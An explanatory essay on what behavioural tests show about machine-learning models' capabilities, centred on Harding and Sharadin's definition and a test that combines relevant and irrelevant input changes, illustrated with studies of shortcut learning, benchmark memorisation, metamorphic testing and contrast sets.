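# What Behavioural Tests Can Show About a Machine-Learning Model's Capabilities

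## What it takes to say that a model can do something

In a behavioural test, a tester gives a machine-learning model questions or tasks and infers what the model can do from its outputs, without examining its internal computation. Claims that a model can pass a bar examination, beat professionals at Go or write an effective phishing email usually rest on such tests. The results can matter a great deal because some capabilities, such as designing a pathogen, are dangerous.

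A model can give a right answer because it worked the answer out, because the question and its solution were in its training data, because a crude rule of thumb happened to fit, or by luck. A right answer alone therefore does not show that the model has the ability being tested. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin asked in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) what people mean when they claim that a model can do something, and what evidence bears on such a claim. Evaluators have begun to adopt their definition, as in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The definition makes sense only in light of the problem it addresses, which takes some vocabulary to state.

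### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple numerical units whose connection strengths (the parameters, or weights) come from training, not a programmer. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words. Developers then train it further on sample responses so that it answers a question instead of only continuing the text, as the raw network might.

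For Harding and Sharadin the model proper is just the core of this machinery: a function that takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. Take the prompt "What is 23 + 34?". A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. The function returns its scores, and if all goes well "57" has the highest. Another program turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax formula

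p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i and T, the temperature, is a number that the tester picks. With T close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. A higher T spreads it out, so the same function can yield 57 on one run and 58 on the next. The program draws a token, adds it to the list, and runs the function again until the answer is complete.

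The *query* in this example is the pair (23, 34), the instance of addition that the tester wants solved. The *input* is the full text the model receives, including the query. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is a different input with the same query. The *background conditions* are everything around the query: the wording, the temperature and other sampling settings, the tokenizer, any instructions a developer puts before the user's message, and any output filters or tools. Harding and Sharadin call a procedure that turns queries into inputs a "prompting strategy". They allow it to be any function from queries to inputs, which will create a problem for a popular view of capability.

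The boundary between a model and its background conditions is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a feature that stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model, while a feature that testers vary is a background condition. If a language model passes every sum to a calculator, the combination adds very well, but on their convention this shows little about the core function. If the calculator is always attached, one may call the combination a new model and ascribe the ability to add to that. The choice matters in practice because many models now work inside a layer of code that writes the prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the task, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call a harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A claim about what "the model" can do should specify whether the harness is included.

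Before testing can begin, "can add" also has to be turned into something checkable. An *operationalisation* does this by specifying which queries count and what counts as success on them. A benchmark is an operationalisation in the form of a fixed dataset and scoring rule. For two-digit addition, the obvious operationalisation uses all 8,100 pairs of positive two-digit integers and counts an output as a success if it matches the sum. Few people would dispute that choice, but any operationalisation of "can tell causes from effects" is much more open to dispute.

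### Three demands on an account of capability

A *capability* is what a model is able to do, and *performance* is what it outputs under given conditions. Harding and Sharadin argue that any account of how the two relate has to meet three demands. They introduce these demands with the example of Kevin, an imaginary person who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

*Reliability* matters because a single success is weak evidence. If Kevin is handed one vase, a forgery, he may well call it a forgery without looking. Similarly, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token at random, with each token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any text. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, it will open its reply to our sum with "57" about once in 50,000 tries, but we would not say that it can add. Evidence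 for a capability should therefore grow with how reliably the model succeeds over a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin sensibly set no single threshold for reliability, since even one success may be cause for concern with something like hate speech.

An account of capability must also distinguish *competence*, the standing capability, from performance. Suppose Kevin is an expert, but the tester examines him in a dark room. He does badly, yet he is still an expert. The same distinction applies to language models. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt or asking for intermediate steps raises their scores on many tasks. "Jailbreak" prompts elicit answers that the same model refuses to give under ordinary conditions. Even a change of tokenizer has improved results on a set of abstract puzzles. The parameters don't change in any of these cases, so it is natural to hold that the model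 already had the capability and only the means of eliciting it improved. A model can therefore fail a test and still have the capability, though it is hard to say how far failures can be excused in this way.

A model can *possess* a capability without *deploying* it. A model that can add keeps that capability as long as its parameters don't change, but it deploys the capability only when its output comes from adding. Similarly, a schoolchild who can add may still copy a neighbour's answer, and the copied answer is not evidence that the child can add.

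The copied answer shows the need for *non-coincidence*. An account must explain why accidental success is not evidence of a capability, and give some way of detecting it. If Kevin now sorts a large collection without a mistake, he might be remembering vases he has already seen with their labels. He might also be separating battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the battered ones all happen to be fakes, or guessing and getting lucky, though luck becomes less credible with every vase. Similarly, a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" can answer correctly by repeating the number in the prompt. If it is told instead to name a random number from 50 to 60 whatever the question, it will be correct about one time in eleven.

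"Coincidence" is a slightly misleading word, because a memorised answer is right for a systematic reason. The accident is that the activity that produced the output matches the one the tester cares about. Harding and Sharadin add that there must be some possible case in which the two activities would give different results. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase there is, they would grant that he can detect forgeries, by an unusual method. Whether a success is coincidental therefore depends on how wide a capability one is claiming. A model that stored all 8,100 two-digit sums could add two-digit numbers by looking them up, but it would lack the wider capability to add. Similarly, Kevin could detect forgeries for an auctioneer who sold only vases he had seen.

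### The orthodox analysis and its weakness

One definition of capability builds on reliability and competence. On this definition, a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries for that task. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, after a family of views about the word "can" in the philosophy of language. They think most people who build and test models work with it, whether or not they would put it in these terms.

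This definition is attractive because the phrase "reliably succeeds across the queries" rules out UNIFORM. The phrase "there are some conditions" still counts the expert in the dark room as capable, since he would do well with the lights on. The definition also fits evaluators' habit of trying one prompt after another and reporting the best score.

The orthodox analysis fails because it counts coincidental success as ability. The Kevin who remembers the labels succeeds reliably, in good light, over the whole collection. If the operationalisation consists of that collection, he meets the definition in full, yet he cannot tell a Ming vase from a forgery he has never seen. Testing him on more vases would expose him, but a larger sample would not fix the analysis if any function from queries to inputs counts as a prompting strategy. One such strategy turns (23, 34) into "Output 57", (24, 34)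 into "Output 58", and so on for every pair of integers. Any model that can copy a number then succeeds on every pair, so it can add according to the orthodox analysis, although whoever wrote the prompts did all the adding.

No competent evaluator would use such prompts, because the model succeeds under them without doing addition. But the orthodox analysis can't exclude them for that reason, since it counts successes regardless of how the model produced them. Harding and Sharadin propose counting only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, so they need a way to tell which outputs are attempts.

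The need also arises in practice. They cite two cases in which a language model scored well on a respectable benchmark but the score was misleading. Both cases concern old models, BERT from 2018 and GPT-4 from 2023, so neither shows what models can do at the end of 2026. The cases are useful for their methods and for showing what can and can't be concluded from the numbers.

### Word overlap in place of inference

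Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The standard benchmark in the late 2010s was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, with 392,702 pairs for training and a separate test set. BERT, a language model from Google, labelled 84% of the test pairs correctly after training on the others. There are three possible labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so random guessing would get about 33% right.

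McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that BERT and three older systems had learned simple rules of thumb instead of inference. In the training data, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 2,158 pairs labelled entailment and in only 261 pairs with a different label. A system that assumed entailment whenever it met such overlap would usually be right on these pairs. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test, HANS, around three such rules. For each rule, they made five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Guessing at random between "entailment" and "non-entailment" would score about 50%.

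| Rule of thumb: the premise entails... | A pair on which the rule fails | BERT, where the rule is right | BERT, where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

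Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores at chance. A system that only found the sentences confusing would have erred in both directions, but BERT answered "entailment" almost regardless of the correct answer, and it was wrong every time a pair swapped subject and object. People also find HANS harder than MNLI, and crowdworkers averaged 76%. But their errors fell evenly, with 75% correct where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not, and three linguists averaged 97%.

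Harding and Sharadin's conclusion that the three rules largely explain BERT's high benchmark score goes further than the figures support. Pairs with complete overlap make up about 0.6% of the MNLI training set (2,419 out of 392,702), so if the test set is similar, the rules as McCoy and colleagues define them apply to very few of its items. Looser versions of the rules may explain more of the score, and so may other cues. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier could score well above chance on MNLI without seeing the premise, partly because crowdworkers tended to put words like "not" into contradictions. HANS does establish the narrower point needed here, that BERT's correct answers on MNLI pairs with heavy overlap were no evidence that it was drawing inferences, and the MNLI score did not reveal this.

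The network could do better with additional training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% (to the nearest point) on all six parts of HANS. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the templates, because when they withheld some templates from training in further runs, BERT's results on those templates ranged from perfect to zero.

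Newer models do better on the benchmark, but it still has the same defects. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of each system's above-chance score survived. A system that falls from 90% to 62% on a three-way task, where chance is 33%, has kept about half. The systems that answer directly, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose items annotators wrote specifically to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

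To test whether exposure to MNLI in training explained the results, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for a link between exposure and robustness and found none. They also wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models in the study showed the same pattern on these, keeping more of their score on items in MNLI's style than on items free of its cues. The cues that remain without the nouns are thus enough to answer a good part of MNLI. This does not show that a model relies on them when the nouns are present, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis interpret the result as mainly a fact about the benchmark.

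### A memorised list of causes and effects

The other episode concerns memory. Researchers assembled the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables with measurements of each, to test statistical methods that try to infer from the measurements alone which variable affects which. The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) lists two such methods, with accuracies of 75% and 83%. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues asked language models the same question in words, using the names of the variables. GPT-3.5 scored 81% and GPT-4 96%. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues later reproduced the finding in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024).

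Kıcıman and colleagues then checked whether the models already knew the dataset. They supplied the opening columns of each row, including its number and the variable names, and asked for the rest. According to the survey, GPT-4 filled in 61% of the remaining cells correctly and reproduced 25% of the rows without error. It could not have inferred these entries from the opening columns alone, so the dataset must have been in its training data, and memorisation may have inflated the 96% score.

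It is harder to say how much of the 96% came from memory. Harding and Sharadin write that GPT-4 had largely memorised the dataset, which fits the results for cells better than those for rows. GPT-3.5 recalled nearly as much as GPT-4 (58% of cells and 19% of rows) but scored fifteen points lower on the causal question, so verbatim recall can hardly explain all of the 96%. But a model might remember which variable was the cause and forget the rest of the row, and the completion test would miss that.

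GPT-4 may also have scored well without recalling the table or inferring causes, because many causal relations are common knowledge and a model trained on wide-ranging text can report them. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that a high score on these pairs, especially by a system that never sees the measurements, does not imply an ability to infer causes. Whether GPT-4 had the capability depends on what "telling cause from effect" means. If it means knowing which way familiar relations run, GPT-4 may well have had it, with or without the leaked table. But the makers of the dataset intended it to test finding the direction from data, which the test as Kıcıman and colleagues posed it did not require.

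Later work on new material supports the worry that models may have memorised old benchmarks. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) studied causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They found that models such as GPT-4 could list all the variables of one well-known small graph when given only its name. They then tested a language-model method on two graphs of roughly similar size, one from the 1990s and one about Alzheimer's disease from a study the model could not have seen. The method's F1 score was 0.93 on the old graph and 0.54 on the new one. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and its maximum is 1. Memory need not explain the whole gap, since the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a good deal and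 it may just be the harder problem.

A contaminated test does not show that the capability is missing. Kasetty and colleagues described small causal systems to GPT-4 in words, told it that someone had forcibly set one of the variables, and asked which causal relations still held. When the variables were named with random letters, so that GPT-4 could not rely on memorised relations, it scored 100% on the two simplest systems and between 78% and 96% on the third. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when they used names from the Tübingen pairs and had the intervention cut the relation that GPT-4 might have memorised. This task differs from the original one, and each condition had only fifteen sets of names. Still, the results are what one would expect of a model that had both a memorised list and some ability to reason about causes.

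In both episodes, the investigators began with a good guess about what else might be producing the right answers. McCoy and colleagues had counted overlapping sentence pairs in the training data, and Kıcıman and colleagues knew that their dataset had been on the web for years. Each team could therefore build a test on which the suspected activity and the capability itself would give different results. Testers often have no such guess, and with a commercial model they often have no access to the training data either. What can they then learn from inputs and outputs alone about whether a right answer came from the capability or from something that coincided with it?

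## A test with two kinds of change to the input

Harding and Sharadin's proposal starts from what philosophers call the conditional analysis of human abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities, this analysis says that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Versions of the idea go back at least to Hume, and it gets most everyday cases right. For example, an adult would succeed if she tried to tie her shoelaces and fail if she tried to lift a bus. The analysis also helps with the problem of coincidental success, because the schoolchild who copies a neighbour's answer is not trying to add.

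Trying is harder to define for a language model, which may have no intentions at all, so Harding and Sharadin replace it with a condition on how the model's output is explained. Their definition applies once the tester has fixed an operationalisation. A model is then able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across the queries, it reliably succeeds at the task when its output is "best explained by its being directed at" that task.

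The if-clause is the only addition to the orthodox analysis. For the prompts that spelled out every answer ("Output 57", "Output 58" and so on), the best explanation of the outputs is that the model is copying a number. The if-clause is therefore false for these prompts, and the outputs don't count for or against the model.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* shortens Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability to whether a system would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) connects the definition with a distinction between two aims of testing. A tester may want to know how well a system does on a particular test, or may be looking for the underlying factors that make systems differ on it, such as the size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve. Two systems that both score 99% may differ a good deal in such a factor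 if the test is too easy to separate them. Harding and Sharadin's definition fits the search for underlying factors, since it discounts successes that come from something other than the capability.

Philosophers have raised two standard objections to the older conditional analysis. The first is that a good golfer can try and fail to sink an easy putt even though she had the ability to sink it. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids this objection because its conditional has to hold only reliably, not every time. The second objection, from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, is harder to answer. He imagined being so averse to red sweets that he could not bring himself to choose one. If he did choose one, he would take it, so the conditional analysis implies that he can take one, but intuitively he cannot.

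Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case, a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt ever gets it to try to produce any. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but one would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They are unsure whether "it would succeed if it tried" is even definitely true or false, given how little "trying" means here. If it is, they would add a condition from the human case, that the model must also have a practically available action that would lead to its doing the task. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to that action.

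### How to tell what an output is directed at

To say that an output was directed at adding is to say that the model gave 57 because 57 is the sum. Philosophers call this kind of explanation by purpose teleological, and they disagree about whether it always comes down to causes inside the agent, such as beliefs and desires. Harding and Sharadin leave that dispute open, since they need only a way to rank such explanations. For them, a good explanation of an output lets one predict what the model would have output if the input had been different. A tester can check this by changing the problem to 24 + 34. If the model was adding, it should give 58, and if it was repeating a number from the prompt, it should give 57 again.

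From this they derive a behavioural test with two conditions. An output counts as directed at the task if and only if

- the model gives a different output when the tester makes a relevant change to the input, and
- the model keeps giving the same output when the tester makes an irrelevant change.

A relevant change alters the query, and an irrelevant change alters other features of the input but not the query. Let f(q, w) be the model's output for an input with query q and other features w. The first condition requires f(q′, w) ≠ f(q, w) for a new query q′, and the second requires f(q, w′) = f(q, w) for new features w′. The test includes only changes that the model could encounter in use. If all its users will write in English, the test excludes translating the question into Korean.

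Neither condition requires the model's answers to be right. A model whose answers are always one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, can pass both, and Harding and Sharadin would say that it tries to add and fails. Their definition has to allow for failed attempts. If only right answers counted as attempts, every attempt would succeed, and the conditional in their definition would be true of any model.

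The worked example uses a plain question and the two trick prompts that produced 57 by accident. The table shows the outputs expected from a competent model, not measured outputs.

| Prompt | Relevant change: 23 becomes 24 | Irrelevant change: "+" becomes "plus" | An attempt to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 becomes 58 (pass) | 57 stays 57 (pass) | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | 57 stays 57 (fail) | 57 stays 57 (pass) | No |
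| The same question, after an instruction to answer everything with a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 becomes, say, 52 (pass) | 57 becomes, say, 60 (fail) | No |

A machine can easily pass either half of the test without looking at the question. If the tester only rewords the question, a machine that always outputs 57 passes every time. If the tester only changes the sum, a machine that draws a new random number each time, with equal chances for each whole number from 50 to 60, passes ten times out of eleven. With one change of each kind, the random machine passes both halves with probability 10/11 × 1/11, or about 8%, which is one reason to make more than one change of each kind. At a sampling temperature near zero, a language model may well produce the same "random" number for all three versions of the prompt, and it would then look like the machine that always outputs 57.

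Harding and Sharadin add that one can test the rival explanation in the same way. To check whether a model is repeating the number in the instruction, one can change 57 to another number and see whether the output changes to match, then change "output" to "say" and see whether the output stays the same. Which changes are relevant depends on the activity. Changing the instruction to "output 60" is relevant to repeating but irrelevant to adding, because it leaves 23 + 34 unchanged. The output still changes to 60, so with this choice of irrelevant change, the second prompt fails both halves of the test for addition.

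### What "relevant" has to mean

In Harding and Sharadin's example, the tester changes one of the two numbers, which always changes the sum. A tester who changes both can turn 23 + 34 into 24 + 33, which also equals 57. A model that adds perfectly then repeats its output and fails the first condition. In total, 37 other ordered pairs of two-digit numbers have the same sum as (23, 34).

If the second condition holds for every irrelevant change, the output depends only on the query, and we can write it as g(q). If the first condition also holds for every relevant change, g never gives the same output for two different queries. No correct adder can meet this requirement, because there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and only 179 possible sums, from 20 to 198. A machine that merely copies out the two numbers ("23, 34") does meet it.

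Changing one number in an arithmetic problem changes the correct answer, but in tasks with few possible answers, a new query often has the same correct answer as the old one. Kevin, the imaginary vase expert, can give only two verdicts. If the tester replaces one forgery with another, Kevin rightly says "forgery" again, yet the first condition, taken literally, implies that he is not trying to detect forgeries. On a yes/no task whose two answers are equally common, a perfect model would repeat its previous answer on half of all randomly chosen new queries.

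Some changes to the input should leave the output the same. If a query is an ordered pair, turning 23 + 34 into 34 + 23 changes the query, but the answer should still be 57. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier findings that some language models good at ordinary addition gave different answers when the numbers were swapped. As written, the first condition would count this error in a model's favour.

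The condition is also too lenient. A model that multiplies instead of adding would answer 782 to the original question, 816 when 23 becomes 24, and 782 again when "plus" replaces the sign, so it would pass the test for addition. This false pass would also distort the assessment of its capability. Since no two two-digit numbers have the same sum and product, the model would seem to be trying to add and failing every time, when it may be very good at addition but have misread the sign.

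Harding and Sharadin do not work through these cases, so the objections are an analysis of their wording, not their own position. They name multiplication as one of the activities a tester should be able to rule out, and a charitable reader can find a better condition in their comments. They write that a relevant change "will involve" a change to the query, which need not mean that every change to the query is relevant. They also explain the example by what one would expect of a model that is in fact adding, and they present the test as only one way of making their definition concrete. Still, anyone who wants to run the test has to decide what should replace "a different output", and there are at least three candidates.

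The simplest fix is to count a change as relevant only if it changes the right answer. This handles the cases of 24 + 33 and Kevin's second forgery. But the multiplier still passes, because its output changes when the right answer changes from 57 to 58. A model that answers every yes/no question backwards also passes. The tester also can no longer use swaps like 34 + 23, where a changed output would be a sign of trouble.

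A stricter test requires the output to change as the task predicts. If the prediction is the right answer itself, trying becomes the same as succeeding, and the conditional becomes trivial. But the prediction can instead be about how two outputs are related. Adding 1 to either number should raise the output by 1, and the tester can check this without knowing any of the correct sums. The model that multiplies breaks this rule, since its output rises by 34. A model that subtracts follows it when the first number changes (−11 becomes −10) but breaks it when the second does. A model that follows the rule for every input must output x + y + c for some fixed c, because getting from 10 + 10 to x + y takes (x − 10) + (y − 10) steps, each of which raises the output by 1. The model whose answers are always 1 too high has c = 1, so it still counts as trying.

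This repair assumes mistakes are more regular than they usually are. For example, a child who forgets to carry gets 59 for 25 + 34 but 50 for 26 + 34. The child is surely trying to add, but the answer falls by 9 when it should rise by 1. To allow for such cases, the tester must either tolerate some violations or have a theory of how attempts go wrong.

The remaining option is to name a rival explanation and choose changes for which it and the task predict different outputs. A model that answers 4 to 2 + 2 may be adding or multiplying, and 3 + 2 will distinguish the two, because adding gives 5 and multiplying gives 6. This method can also handle the child who forgets to carry, because "adding without carrying" can go on the list of explanations, and it predicts 50 exactly. Harding and Sharadin likewise write that to rule out that a model is doing something else, one must find changes for which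 the two activities would produce different outputs. If a model answers correctly because of leaked test data, for instance, it should fail on an unseen item. They regard the work of McCoy and colleagues on word overlap, and of Kıcıman and colleagues on the cause-effect pairs, as examples of this practice.

Naming rivals seems the best of the three. The definition requires the best explanation, and an explanation can be best only among candidates. Naming rivals also works well with predicted changes, since the tester has to know what each candidate predicts before choosing a change that separates them. However, the result depends on which candidates are listed. An output that fits addition better than it fits multiplication or repetition might fit an explanation nobody thought of even better.

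### Older tests of the same shape

Software engineers developed tests like this decades ago, for a different reason. They normally test a program by comparing its output with the right answer, but often nobody knows the right answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new test cases from those that a program had apparently got right, on the assumption that it still contained a fault. One of their examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. An error in one line makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the program correctly returns position 6. It should also find the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, at positions 5 and 7, but it finds neither. These follow-up inputs reveal that the program reached its correct answer by a faulty method,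 because Chen and colleagues chose them to expose a particular kind of fault. A tester of language models might similarly choose changes to check a particular rival explanation.

Another of their examples is the shortest route between two points in a large network, which is hard to check by hand. If every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and compare the two distances. As with 34 + 23, the output must stay the same even though the query changes.

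Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the general form R_i ⇒ R_o: if two inputs stand in the relation R_i, their outputs must stand in the relation R_o. For example, if one number is minus the other, their squares must be equal. This form is more flexible than Harding and Sharadin's two conditions because R_o can be any relation the task requires, such as "equal", "different", "greater by one" or "reversed". In language tasks, a paraphrase should usually not change the output. If the model has to name a one-way relation between two people, such as who employs whom, swapping the people should reverse its answer.

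Terragni and colleagues collected 191 such relations from the research literature and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Over some 560,000 tests, the models broke the relations 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% of the time for individual relations. But when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were genuine. In the rest, the change had accidentally altered the meaning, or the two outputs differed in an acceptable way. If that share holds throughout, the true rate is nearer 11%. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes these false alarms as a major remaining challenge. The models are now old, but the false alarms come largely from the ambiguity of language, which newer models do not remove.

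Researchers on language processing took up the idea well before that. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a method called CheckList, with two kinds of test modelled on metamorphic ones. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about an airline when the task is to judge the tweet's mood. In a directional test, the change has a known effect. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the model should not judge its mood to be more positive. In late 2019 Google's commercial system for this task failed the place-name test on 21% of tweets. When Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases, the system's mood score rose by more than 0.1 in 35% of cases. Read literally, Harding and Sharadin's first condition would count those rises as passes, since the output did change.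 The directional test rightly counts them as failures.

CheckList also includes a test in which the same kind of edit should change the model's answer in some cases but not in others. The model must decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. If the tester changes a person's name in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If the tester changes it in only one, the questions can no longer be duplicates. BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which both scored about 91% on the standard test set, failed 12% and 9% of the tests with the name changed in both questions, but 35% and 30% of those with it changed in only one. Both models handled the edit much better when it should not affect the answer.

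In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, developed what amounts to the first repair, in which the right answer has to change. A contrast set is a small group of test items that experts make by slightly editing an existing item, usually so that its correct label flips. One original item pairs a photograph with the true statement that "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" are face to face in it. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false but leaves nearly all the wording intact, so any superficial cue in the wording that gave away the original answer now suggests the wrong one. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25 points lower on them than on the original items.

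Gardner and colleagues score a model as consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every item correctly. This is a sensible measure of success, but it cannot distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. They describe contrast sets as nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model's answer changes although the right answer does not. In the two-sided test, an adversarial example is a failure on an irrelevant change, whereas a contrast set tests how the model responds to relevant changes. They warn that contrast sets can reveal a fault but never confirm its absence, because no annotator can label every input near the original.

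Testers often use only irrelevant changes, such as paraphrases and typing errors, because a program can produce them by the thousand. Edits that change the right answer are much harder to automate because, as Gardner and colleagues remark, this usually takes a model that can already do the task. They recommended that the makers of each dataset write the edits themselves, which takes about a week's work for a thousand items. Arithmetic is unusual, since anyone can change a 23 to a 24 and work out the new answer.

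Engineers use all these tests to find faults, but Harding and Sharadin use the same pattern to decide what an output is evidence of. When a system's verdict on a tweet depends on the name of the country, Ribeiro and colleagues count this as a bug, while Harding and Sharadin do not count the verdict as an attempt to judge the tweet's mood.

### Stable outputs that ignore what matters

Recent experiments support using both kinds of change. In a 2026 competition on mathematical reasoning, entrants predicted whether a model's correct answer to a problem would survive changes to the problem. The organisers used six kinds of rewriting that preserve the answer and one that adds a premise contradicting the rest of the problem, so that the right response is to report that there is no solution. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues entered the competition and, in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), describe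 running the small reasoning model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on 164 competition problems with such a contradiction. The model flagged the contradiction in none of 274 samples and returned the answer to the original problem in 44% of them. A tester who only reworded the problems would have counted those answers as stable.

The reason the model kept the old answer is less clear. It may have recognised the original problem, or it may have treated the contradiction as a misprint, as some human solvers would. Ishraq and colleagues also cut off its reasoning at 16,000 tokens. In a sample from the competition itself, they found that the added contradiction was the decisive change for 43% of the verdicts and that surface changes rarely mattered, but only seven problems were eligible for that count.

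Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, ran both halves of the test on a large scale and scored them separately. The nine models take an image and a caption and return a score for how well they match. For 40,000 photographs, each with five human-written captions, Lee generated paraphrases, for example by adding "a photo of" or making an active sentence passive, and "flips", which change one word to make the caption false. "A cat sitting on top of a bike" might become "A person sitting on top of a bike". If s(I, c) is the score for image I and caption c, the invariance error is the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)| over paraphrases c′. For the flips c†, Lee measured the average drop in score, s(I, c) − s(I, c†), and how often the true caption outscored the flipped one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

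| Model | Invariance error (lower is better) | Average drop after a flip | True caption scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 90% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 91% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 54% |
| SigLIP base (384-pixel images) | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46% |

On paraphrases alone, the large SigLIP model looks almost as good as OpenCLIP. The flips clearly separate the two, because the large SigLIP model's score hardly depends on whether the caption is true. The base SigLIP model's scores do change after a flip, which would satisfy a condition that required only a different output, but on average they rise when they should fall. In the example of the cat on the bike, it gave the higher score to the caption about a person.

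There is some reason for caution about the SigLIP results. These models recognise objects well in other tests, so their near-chance scores at telling a cat from a person are strange, and a fault in how the captions reached them still needs to be ruled out. Lee used each model's official preprocessing and attributes the gap to training: CLIP-style models learn to rank captions against each other, while SigLIP learns to score each image-caption pair separately. The raw scores of different models also may not be on the same scale, which makes the invariance errors harder to compare than the percentages.

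The flips are also fairly crude, since they come from lists of eleven objects, eleven colours and five numbers and never change negation or who is doing what to whom. The smaller of OpenAI's two CLIP models scored the true caption higher than the flipped one in 95% of cases when the object changed, but in only 66% when the number did. Its overall rate fell from 87% to 75% when Lee paraphrased a caption before flipping it, so a model can pass the paraphrase and flip tests separately and do worse when the two changes are combined.

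In some areas a tester cannot easily say how the output should change, so it may seem possible to test only with irrelevant changes to the input. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, wanted to know whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. They had no answer key, and using another language model as judge would have presupposed the ability they were testing. So they gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 short moral cases and asked for a list of the relevant features in each. They then repeated the request with distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, extra details or somebody else's chat history. A separate program converted the lists to vectors and scored how similar they were in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

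The number of features on the lists often changed, but the content stayed similar, with average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86. Kilov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models track what matters morally. They acknowledge, however, that a model could appear perfectly invariant with no moral sensitivity if it gave the same generic list ("harm, fairness, consent") for every case, like the machine that always outputs 57.

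Their design guards against this better than the warning suggests. To establish what counted as a low score, they measured how similar each model's lists were for pairs of unrelated cases. This floor was between 0.57 and 0.69. Moving to an unrelated case is a relevant change, since it replaces the whole query. A model that gave one list for everything would have a floor close to 1, and its score under distraction could not exceed that floor. All eight models scored at least about 0.16 above their own floors, so their lists depended on the case. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 under several of the distractions, which suggests that the measure can detect a failure.

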